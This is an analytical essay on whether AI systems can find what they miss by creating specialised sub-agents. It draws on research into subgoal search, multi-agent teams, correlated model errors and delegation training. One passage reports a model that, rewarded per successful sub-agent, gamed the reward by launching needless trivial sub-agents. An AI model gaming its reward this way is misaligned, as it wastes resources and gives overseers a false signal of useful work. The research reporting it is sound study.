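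Zawalski and colleagues trace much of the difference to errors in the value function, which estimates the distance to a solution. Solvers with different styles take different numbers of steps, so a program that learns from all of them makes inconsistent estimates. When the researchers added random errors to the estimates, the success rate of a step-by-step search fell from nearly 100% to 0% at the highest error levels, while the best subgoal search was almost unaffected. Good and bad options differ more after several steps than after one, so errors are less likely to change which option looks best. The researchers calculated that if estimates can be wrong by up to 20 steps either way and the program compares three options at a time, a single-step search advances by 0.025 steps per action on average, while a search with eight-step subgoals advances by 0.175, seven times as much.

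Subgoals also helped when there were many possible actions. When the programs were given 100 copies of every move on the Rubik's Cube, the success rates of the step-by-step searches fell sharply, in some cases to below 35%, while those of the subgoal searches barely changed. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, the best subgoal search ran into dead ends 8.86% of the time, compared with 13.7% to 22% for the step-by-step methods.

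Subgoals could be too far ahead to be useful. Doubling the distance to them made one method's performance collapse on unfamiliar Sokoban layouts, because the program had trouble predicting states it could actually reach.

In the experiment, searching with subgoals resisted random errors in judgement, but a creator with blind spots makes the same errors repeatedly. A baker who underrates dense rye does so every time, and looking eight steps ahead would not help her if she underrates all eight steps. The component that proposes subgoals also learned from existing solutions, so it would probably propose few subgoals in regions that those solutions avoid. Subgoals therefore seem more useful for searching regions that a creator neglects for lack of effort than for searching its blind spots.

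### The room with two exits

The combined result can be poor even if every sub-program completes its part perfectly. Dietterich (2000) explains why in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In reinforcement learning, a program uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for which action to take in each situation. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the program learns a policy for each.

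Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality, the weaker standard.

His example is a robot in a room with an upper and a lower door. Both doors lead to a second room, which contains the robot's goal. The robot loses one point for every move. One subtask is to leave the first room, and the other is to reach the goal from the second. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one.

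Suppose the robot stands one move from the lower door and three from the upper. The sub-program for leaving the room takes the lower door because it is the quickest way out. The whole journey then takes 1 + 6 = 7 moves, whereas going through the upper door would have taken 3 + 2 = 5. Each sub-program has done its own task as well as possible, so the policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

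Both sub-programs lose a point for every move, as the whole system does, and neither gains from a longer journey, so there is no conflict of interest. A more capable sub-program would not help, because the existing one already finds the nearest door every time but has no information about what lies beyond the doors. The Fidelity premise can therefore fail even when a sub-program has no aims of its own and no purpose is lost when one program hands a subgoal to another.

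The sub-program can choose correctly if it is given a value for each door. If it loses two more points for leaving by the upper door and six more for leaving by the lower, it compares a total loss of 5 with one of 7 and chooses the upper door. But finding those values requires working out the journey through the second room. Dietterich describes an earlier method, by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin, that starts with guesses and corrects them after each attempt. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the divided problem repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the original problem whole.

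Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because a subtask is easier to learn and reuse when its solution does not depend on its context. In his main example, a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them off. It can learn once how to drive to a given place and use that skill for both steps, because the best route does not depend on whether it is carrying a passenger. Language-model agents that divide a task among sub-agents face a similar choice about how much context to pass on.

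Dietterich also found it easy to make mistakes in defining when a subtask has succeeded. Suppose the robot can move back through the doors, and the programmer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. This looks natural and matches the definition for the first room. But unless the robot is already close to the goal, it completes the subtask soonest by going back through a door. The first sub-program then sends it out of the first room again, and the two repeat this forever, each completing its subtask every time. Counting only the goal as success fixes this case, but Dietterich warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

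## Whether specialised sub-programs find what their creator misses

If an AI overlooks an area because it didn't put enough effort into searching it, it can send almost any sub-program to search there. To overcome a blind spot, it needs sub-programs whose mistakes differ from its own and from one another's, not just more sub-programs.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose that n searchers look for the same target, that each one misses it with probability q, and that one searcher's failure makes another's no more likely. The probability that they all miss it is

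qⁿ

With q = 0.5 and n = 10, that is about 0.001. Now suppose there is also a probability s that the target lies in a blind spot they all share, and that q applies only when it does not. The probability that they all miss it becomes

s + (1 − s)qⁿ

With s = 0.2, a single searcher misses the target 60% of the time, three all miss it 30% of the time, and ten all miss it about 20% of the time, roughly 200 times as often as before. A hundred searchers would still all miss it about 20% of the time, but halving s cuts the figure for ten to about 10%. A creator with ten sub-programs therefore gains far more from making them less alike than from adding another ninety.

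Engineers have been testing the assumption of independence since the 1980s, because a technique called N-version programming relies on it. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-defence program, and the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independent ones would. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), testing 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

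Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Sub-programs have the same problem, however differently their creator builds them, because they all work from that creator's instructions.

Combining versions still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style, so a creator that runs one model under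 ten different job descriptions probably gets less variety than the descriptions suggest.

### Ways to make searchers differ

A creator can give its searchers separate objectives. If a baker tells an apprentice to make the densest loaf that customers will finish, the apprentice will test recipes the baker never would. The creator can also reward novelty by scoring each find on how little it resembles earlier ones, which requires a measure of resemblance but no judgement of quality.

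Another method is to keep an archive of the best candidate of each kind, as the algorithm MAP-Elites does. The baker could draw a grid with flours along one side and densities along the other, and replace the loaf in a square only when she bakes a better one of the same kind. A dense rye then competes only with other dense ryes, so her dislike of dense bread does not eliminate it. But she has to think of sorting by density, and if she chooses a loaf for the shop by her own taste, she will still pass over the rye.

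### A team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues applied some of these ideas to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained a team of ten players inside one neural network, using as many games as they used to train a single AlphaZero. Player 0 was rewarded only for results. Each of the others also earned a reward for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate. This extra reward fell to zero once the two were different enough, leaving only the reward for results.

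The players developed different habits in castling, pawn structure and openings. The researchers then tried them on five sets of puzzles that are hard for computers. To choose among the players' moves, they took the players whose own estimates were close to the highest and used the move of the least optimistic one. They also calculated how the team would have done with a perfect choice, counting a puzzle as solved if any player solved it. The table gives the change from player 0 working alone. Player 0 matched or beat the ordinary AlphaZero on most of the sets.

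| Puzzle set | Team with the practical rule | Team with a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| STS | +0.39% | at least +2.63% |
| Challenge | 0% | at least +11.1% |
| Penrose | −0.61% | at least +4.41% |
| Hard Talkchess | +9.16% | at least +15.79% |
| Lichess | +1.67% | at least +2.52% |

On the Challenge set, other players found solutions that player 0 had missed, but the team gained nothing because the selection rule did not choose them. Coverage requires both finding a good candidate and recognising it, and the team was much better at finding candidates than at recognising them. These results come from a single training run, but smaller runs also showed a gap between the practical rule and perfect selection.

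On the Lichess puzzles, Zahavy and colleagues compared a team of different players with repeated attempts by player 0, which made different random choices each time. The team did better for every team size and amount of search they tested, so variety helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts.

The team also beat AlphaZero in matches. Player 0 was about 30 points stronger on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, or a score of about 57%. The researchers chose based on each player's results in hundreds of other games from the same opening. A creator can choose among its sub-programs in the same way when it meets a type of problem often and learns afterwards whether it succeeded.

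### Sub-programs that hunt for weaknesses

A sub-program can also search directly for its creator's errors, as the attacker that beat KataGo did. DeepMind built this kind of search into the training of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Some of the game's strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a program that practises only against itself can cycle through them without improving.

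*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of twelve learning agents. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league, including its past members. An exploiter did not have to play well in general. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so they would find new specialist strategies, which the main agents then met in training and learned to counter. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 distinct players, and the final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

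In a smaller test, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. These results are good evidence that specialised sub-programs can find and help to repair what their creator misses, but humans had supplied much of the variety. Every agent began by imitating human games, because Vinyals and colleagues thought that a program exploring by itself would be very unlikely to discover strategies such as building and using an air force. A version trained with no human data was rated 149.

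AlphaStar's exploiters may not have found every weakness. The official matches did not test whether opponents who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that a later system's exploiters, which were given specific goals, were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

### Programs that write search programs

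AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, comes closest to what the reply describes. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the resulting programs, and the models build on the best ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system keeps the programs varied with MAP-Elites or with "islands", populations that evolve separately.

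In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search algorithms instead of direct solutions. The language model uses a lot of compute to design a search strategy, but the resulting program needs little to run on a large scale. This is almost exactly what the reply describes, a creator making small specialised searchers.

Specialised sub-programs find what their creator misses on at least some problems. Google DeepMind reported that on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports that a system of the same type made further advances on the problem of fitting as many ones as possible into a grid of ones and zeros without creating certain forbidden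 patterns.

Problems like these are hard to solve but easy to check, so the evaluator can recognise good solutions, which the chess team found difficult. A strange-looking program that scores well stays in the population even if the language model would have predicted that it would fail, but the model still has to propose it. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) finds that the supply of good ideas can limit progress in broader scientific fields, and adds a component that searches outside research for them.

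### Do language models think alike?

If sub-agents are language models, their ideas may overlap a great deal. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from one model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of different models may therefore offer little diversity.

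Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these have a similarity score of only about 0.11. Answers to the same request that express different ideas score about 0.7 because they share a topic and a format. Pairs of answers in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. But nobody has shown that humans' answers would vary more, and humans too have repeatedly compared time to a river, since Heraclitus.

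Schaeffer and colleagues also asked models to avoid clichés or to write as a poet known for startling images. The answers became more varied by the original study's measure, and the most common idea appeared less often. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. A creator that tells its sub-agents to be original may get rarer ideas more often without getting many new ones.

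Factual questions can show whether models make the same mistakes, which metaphors cannot do because they have no right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

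Models also share errors when they estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts the correlation between different models' errors at about 0.65 on its more robust measures. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than across families, so using models from several developers may not reduce shared errors much.

Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. One possible reason is that these models no longer make careless mistakes but still make the same plausible ones. If this pattern continued, shared errors would make up more of the remaining errors as capability grew. But a superintelligence might avoid this by training its searchers on something other than human writing.

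### A theorem about diverse groups

The best-known theoretical argument for diversity comes from the economists Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, each problem solver starts somewhere in a search space and improves its candidate until it gets stuck, and another then continues from there. They assume that

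- no solver ever ends up with something worse than it started with,
- no solver finds the best candidate from every starting point,
- for every candidate except the best, some solver in the population can improve on it, and
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger random draw. This is because the best individuals in a very large draw are all alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

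Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 candidate solutions in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. With steps of up to 20, ten randomly chosen solvers reached 96.08 on average, and the ten best reached 93.52.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's theorem trivial. She gives an example with six solvers. A group of fifty drawn at random, with repeats allowed, almost certainly includes all six, and Hong and Page assume that the six together always find the best candidate. The best fifty from 10,000 random draws are almost certainly all copies of one solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson also found an error in the original statement of the theorem, which needs the extra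 condition that no two candidates have the same value.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation, but doubts that diversity explains its result. When she picked the most diverse groups possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group. Later work has mostly agreed with the critics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply to Thompson and offers a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when.

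Thompson's complaint about clones has less force for software, because an AI can run fifty copies of itself, whereas an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant. As the theorem correctly states, a more varied group could beat those copies. The assumption that some solver can always improve on a candidate solution is a bigger problem for the reply. It amounts to assuming that the solvers share no blind spot (s = 0), which a defender of Coverage has to establish.

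### Designing for an unknown blind spot

A creator cannot aim a sub-program at a blind spot it does not know about, but it can vary its designs at random and see which succeed. Suppose that one random design in 100 avoids the blind spot and finds the target. The chance that every design fails is then 37% with 100 independent designs and less than 1% with 500. With enough computing power, the creator could therefore find the target without knowing what its blind spot is. Random variation may even work better than careful planning, because planned designs reflect the creator's own idea of which differences matter.

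This only works if something other than the creator's judgement determines what counts as success. The rules of StarCraft, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment can do that. The baker could let customers taste everything her apprentices bake, instead of judging the loaves herself.

The searchers also have to reach the right region, which was AlphaZero's main difficulty. After a modest amount of training, it solved 3.64% of the Penrose puzzles, which people had composed or collected to confuse computers. When Zahavy and colleagues let it start practice games from those positions, without giving it the solutions, it learned to solve 96.23%. When they trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others from the same set, it solved 88.24%, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a quite different one, the solve rate was only 11.76%. AlphaZero could teach itself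 the solutions, but it relied on humans to find the positions it misjudged.

### What humans add

Experiments on humans and AI working together are less encouraging. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. The AI systems in those experiments are now well out of date, and most of the tasks were decisions in which both partners judged the same case, which is different from having people search regions that an AI ignores.

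Whether people would find what an AI misses depends partly on how much their errors differ from the AI's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, averaging three forecasts reduces the mean squared error by about 15% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% when the correlation is 0.2. However, the human figure comes from different questions, and it measures how much humans' errors differ from one another's, which may not match how much they differ from an AI's.

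A weaker forecaster can still improve on a stronger one. If neither is biased, a suitably weighted average of the two beats the better one alone whenever

r < a/b

where r is the correlation between their errors, a is the typical size of the better forecaster's errors, and b is the typical size of the other's. If a human's errors are twice as large as an AI's and r is 0.2, giving the human one-seventh of the weight reduces the mean squared error by about 9%. If they are ten times as large, the gain is only about 1% even when the errors are completely unrelated. Humans who merely contribute to an average therefore become almost worthless as the AI improves.

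A weaker partner can be more useful in search than in other tasks, because a single good find can be worth a great deal however many bad suggestions came before it. The composers of chess puzzles were far worse players than AlphaZero and still found positions that it misjudged. But somebody has to test the bad suggestions too, and a human's advantage over a randomly designed sub-program depends on how many bad suggestions there are.

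Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should build AI to do research with humans instead of replacing them. They think this would be faster, because humans and AI currently excel at different things, and safer, because humans could steer. Their position paper reports no experiments. They expect AI to overtake humans in more and more respects, and successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. Their argument about speed therefore applies mainly before superintelligence, but their argument about steering doesn't depend on humans being good at searching.

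## What creating sub-agents costs and when it pays

A sub-program is worth creating only if it uses fewer resources than its creator would to find the same things, or finds things its creator would have missed. Language-model agents already create sub-agents for research, programming and proof, and measurements show that how well this works depends heavily on the task.

### What the creator pays for

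Suppose the baker hires an apprentice to explore rye bread. She has to tell him what she wants and what she has already tried, or he will bake the same loaves again. She pays for his flour. When he comes back she has to taste his bread, and if she has several apprentices she has to work out which of their discoveries go together. A creator has the same five costs:

- writing the task,
- passing on the context, meaning whatever the creator has learned that bears on the task,
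- running the sub-program,
- checking its results, and
- combining them with other results.

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an orchestrator that specifies each sub-agent's instructions, starting context, tools and language model. They point out that too much context distracts a sub-agent, while too little can leave out something critical.

Context is a particular problem because a language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. A long task can fill the creator's window, which is a good reason to create a sub-agent with a nearly empty one. But the sub-agent also starts without most of what the creator has learned, and whatever the creator passes on takes up some of the free space.

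Developers usually count running costs in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write that agents use 15 times as many tokens, citing a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on its multi-agent research system. They do not say what Anthropic compared the agents with, so the figure does not establish that a team uses 15 times as many tokens as one agent doing the same task.

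The costs are easier to compare if they are all in the same unit, evaluations at the creator's own price. Let F be the cost of writing the task and passing on the context, V the cost of checking and combining, and p the price of one evaluation by the sub-program as a fraction of the creator's price. A sub-program that replaces N of the creator's evaluations saves resources if F + pN + V is less than N, which for p below 1 means

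N > (F + V) / (1 − p)

If F and V together equal 500 evaluations and p is one half, the sub-program has to replace more than 1,000 evaluations before it saves anything. A copy of the creator has p = 1, so it never saves resources in this way, but it can still save time by working in parallel. Dividing a search well can also reduce N, with or without sub-programs.

### The price of searching 991 more regions

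In the earlier example, a system with a budget of 100,000 evaluations sampled 1,000 regions of 10,000 candidates each and searched nine of them fully. Searching the other 991 regions would take 991 × 10,000 = 9.91 million evaluations, about 99 times the original budget.

Suppose the creator receives a second budget of 100,000. A specialised sub-program can search all 991 regions within that budget only if each of its evaluations uses at most about 1% of what one of the creator's evaluations uses (100,000 ÷ 9,910,000). Even at that limit, the search would use the whole budget and leave nothing for anything else.

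The overhead of writing and briefing programs matters a great deal if every region gets its own. The second budget is about 101 evaluations per region. If the overhead for each program is 50 evaluations, the budget used per evaluation has to fall to about 0.5% of its original level. If the overhead is more than 101, no reduction is enough. A single program that works in every region avoids this problem but is less specialised.

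The sub-program has to be accurate as well as efficient, because checking its finds can use up the budget just as quickly. If it wrongly reports one candidate in 100 as excellent, it returns about 99,000 false finds, and testing them at the creator's rate takes almost the whole second budget. With one error in 1,000, testing takes about a tenth of that budget.

The creator can relax the requirement by accepting some risk of missing something. In a region with ten excellent candidates, about 670 samples give an even chance of finding at least one. Sampling all 991 regions this way takes about 664,000 evaluations, which fit the second budget if each uses 15% of the resources the creator would need.

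Fixed routines, such as the search programs that AlphaEvolve writes, can be this cheap. The reported savings for sub-agents are much smaller. Ruan and colleagues had a language model revise their orchestrator's instructions after seeing its results and costs, so that the orchestrator learned when a cheaper model was good enough. This cut the average cost by 18.5% and raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, by about three percentage points. The same saving would stretch the second budget to about 123,000 evaluations, or 1.2% of the 9.91 million. Ruan and colleagues were balancing cost against accuracy rather than minimising cost, so a determined creator could probably save more, but it would have to do better by a very large factor.

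### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams described here. They tested each language model alone and in four kinds of team:

- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents and checks their results.
- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
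- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some debate.

Nine models tried four sets of tasks and eight of them tried two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and design. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each team member had less computing available than a single agent did.

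| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

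The orchestrator raised the success rate in financial analysis from the single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all the tasks and team designs, the average change relative to the single agent was −0.3%.

Dividing a task among sub-agents helps when its parts are independent, as with the subgoals in Korf's formula. Financial analysis and crafting score almost the same on the study's measure of complexity, but their results with sub-agents were at opposite extremes. In a financial task, one sub-agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation, and neither has to wait for the other. In a crafting task, a single agent typically needs three turns to look up the recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item. The orchestrator gave one sub-agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the messages between them used up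 the budget.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop paying once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the main effect of adding agents has the same sign as

0.040 − 0.236z

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. This makes sense, because a team has less to add when one agent usually succeeds anyway.

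The exact threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is in doubt. Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains significant under stricter tests. But that result reflects the tendency of teams to do well on tasks that single agents also do well, and the term that produces the ceiling, −0.236z, does not pass those tests. The rule also has exceptions in both directions. The centralised team did worse than the single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and the decentralised team did 5.6% better on office work, even though the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. Still, the rule fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work.

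The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model is better at ranking the designs. It picked the best one in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% expected from random choice.

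Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are not relative failure rates but estimates of how much extra effort coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. On average, single agents failed 53% of tasks, independent teams 63% and centralised teams 54%. An orchestrator's checks seem to prevent most of the damage, but on these averages they only bring a team back to about the level of a single agent.

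Coordination also takes many more steps. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. For n agents, the researchers fitted the number of turns as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. They also report that centralised teams had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents. That is hard to square with equal token budgets and almost equal success rates, so the number of turns is probably the safer measure of overhead.

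In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within a centralised team. Teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents, for all three developers' models. A creator that saves money by using weaker sub-agents may therefore lose more performance than it would by using a weaker orchestrator.

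### Sub-agents with different proof strategies

In formal verification, a program's author proves mathematically that the code meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. Because checking takes very little effort, formal verification should suit sub-agents. Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), compared a single agent with an orchestrator that used sub-agents on 423 problems in the proof language Lean. The single agent, running on GPT-5.4, could search a library of known results and submit proofs. The orchestrator sent out sub-agents with advice to try different strategies. Each system could call the model up to 50 times per problem.

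| System | Problems solved | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 95.0% | 52,000 |
| Sub-agents without earlier search results | 67.8% | 75,000 |
| Longer-running sub-agents that the orchestrator can resume | 81.8% | 57,000 |
| The same, with new sub-agents inheriting earlier work | 88.2% | 55,000 |

Much of the difference between the designs comes from how much context the sub-agents received. In the weakest design, they received the unfinished proof but not the searches that had led to it. In the first round they made about 11.5 library searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the single agent, and later sub-agents repeated earlier ones' searches. Passing on the full record of earlier work reduced this waste. The better designs also gave each sub-agent ten turns instead of five, so context does not explain the whole improvement.

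The single agent ended up solving more problems than even the best team of sub-agents on all three sets: 96.5% against 94.2% on the easiest, 96.3% against 87.8% on the next, and 87.1% against 72.6% on the hardest. But on the hardest set, the sub-agents led for a time. They had solved 51.6% of the problems after an average of 101,000 tokens each, while the single agent had solved 32.3% after 94,000. The single agent overtook them at about 120,000 tokens.

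Yao suggests that a single agent tends to persist with its first strategy. On the hardest set, it solved 20 of the 62 problems in its first 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten, perhaps because it had changed its approach. Sub-agents that start with different strategies may find a workable one sooner. But some proofs need long refinement of a single strategy, and the orchestrator can interrupt that work each time it steps in. If Yao is right, sub-agents help a creator that has a limited budget and is stuck on a poor approach, while a creator that has enough budget to continue may do better alone.

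### Teaching a model to delegate

The agents in these two studies received instructions for working with sub-agents but no special training in it. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to delegate. Their agents write and run short programs that can call a function, launch_subagent. The function takes a goal, starts a new copy of the same model with an empty context window, and returns the copy's answer. An agent can launch several copies at once or wait for one to finish before launching the next, and each copy can launch more, up to a set number of levels.

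An agent that launches k sub-agents receives the reward

R = s + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

where s is its own success on a scale from 0 to 1, s₁ to s_k are the successes of its sub-agents, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. An agent with no sub-agents receives s. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds and has two successful sub-agents out of three earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. One that fails while all its sub-agents succeed earns only 0.4.

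The formula averages the sub-agents' successes because adding them up would give the agent a reason to create needless work. With a bonus of 0.4 for each success, ten trivial sub-agents would earn 4 points, four times as much as completing the task. When Gandhi and colleagues tried adding up the successes, the model launched more and more sub-agents for easy and unnecessary jobs, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. If training rewards an AI for making sub-programs, it can therefore make ones that aren't worth having.

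The researchers used the bonus in only one of their three experiments, because the models in the other two already delegated to some extent. In one experiment, a small model had to craft items from invented recipes, some of which required long chains of other items. It trained only on medium tasks, with chains four to six levels deep, and was then given easy tasks of two or three levels and hard ones of seven to nine. In another, a larger model had to answer questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The third experiment was web research. The table compares models trained with and without sub-agents. Its steps and times cover only tasks on which both versions had some success.

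| Tasks | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents | Steps with sub-agents | Time with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crafting | 97% | 100% | 1.9 times as many | 1.3 times as long |
| Medium crafting | 87% | 98% | 1.8 times | 0.55 times |
| Hard crafting | 20% | 88% | 2.8 times | 0.41 times |
| Long transcripts (average score) | 20.3% | 32.0% | 8.7 times | 14 times |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 23 times | 18 times |

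On hard crafting tasks, the sub-agents did nearly three times as much work in less than half the time, because many ran at once. In web research, each answer usually leads to the next question, so only 1.6% of sub-agent launches ran in parallel, compared with 83.9% in crafting. On the transcripts, the sub-agents were slower because they read the text in sections, while the single agent mostly searched for matching words, which is quick but unreliable.

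These gains are compatible with the heavy losses on crafting that Kim and colleagues found, because the typical task in that study took only three turns. Gandhi and colleagues also found that sub-agents added little on easy tasks and took longer. More importantly, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same amount of computing, whereas Gandhi and colleagues let the agents with helpers take many more steps. In web research, a single agent that took 23 times as many steps might have closed some of the gap. The result on hard crafting tasks is better evidence that delegation itself helps, since the single agent's context window was large enough for the whole task and it still succeeded only 20% of the time.

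The sub-agents in this method are copies, so they share the model's blind spots. They add fresh working space and a way to divide long tasks. The method also needs a way to score each sub-agent's work. In the crafting experiment a program could check it exactly, but in the other two the researchers used another language model as the judge.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, has applied similar training on a larger scale. Its model K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents in parallel and make more than 1,500 tool calls on one task. The company says this delivers better results 4.5 times faster than working through the steps in sequence. In one example, the orchestrator defines 100 specialist subjects on YouTube and sends a sub-agent to find the top three creators in each.

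Only the orchestrator learns during this training, and the sub-agents run on a fixed earlier version of the model. If both changed at once, it would be hard to tell which had contributed to a good result. The reward includes a term for running sub-agents in parallel, because the orchestrator may otherwise do everything itself. Another term rewards finished work, which discourages the orchestrator from launching useless sub-agents to collect the first reward.

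Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that the later model K2.6 needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer "critical steps" in large searches. These are the steps in the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. If 100 sub-agents take ten steps each at the same time, they add ten critical steps but do 1,000 steps of work. The company's figures therefore show that sub-agents save time, but not whether they save computing power. A hundred copies of the creator could finish the 991 regions sooner, but they would need the same 9.91 million evaluations.

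### Newer models and the scale of use

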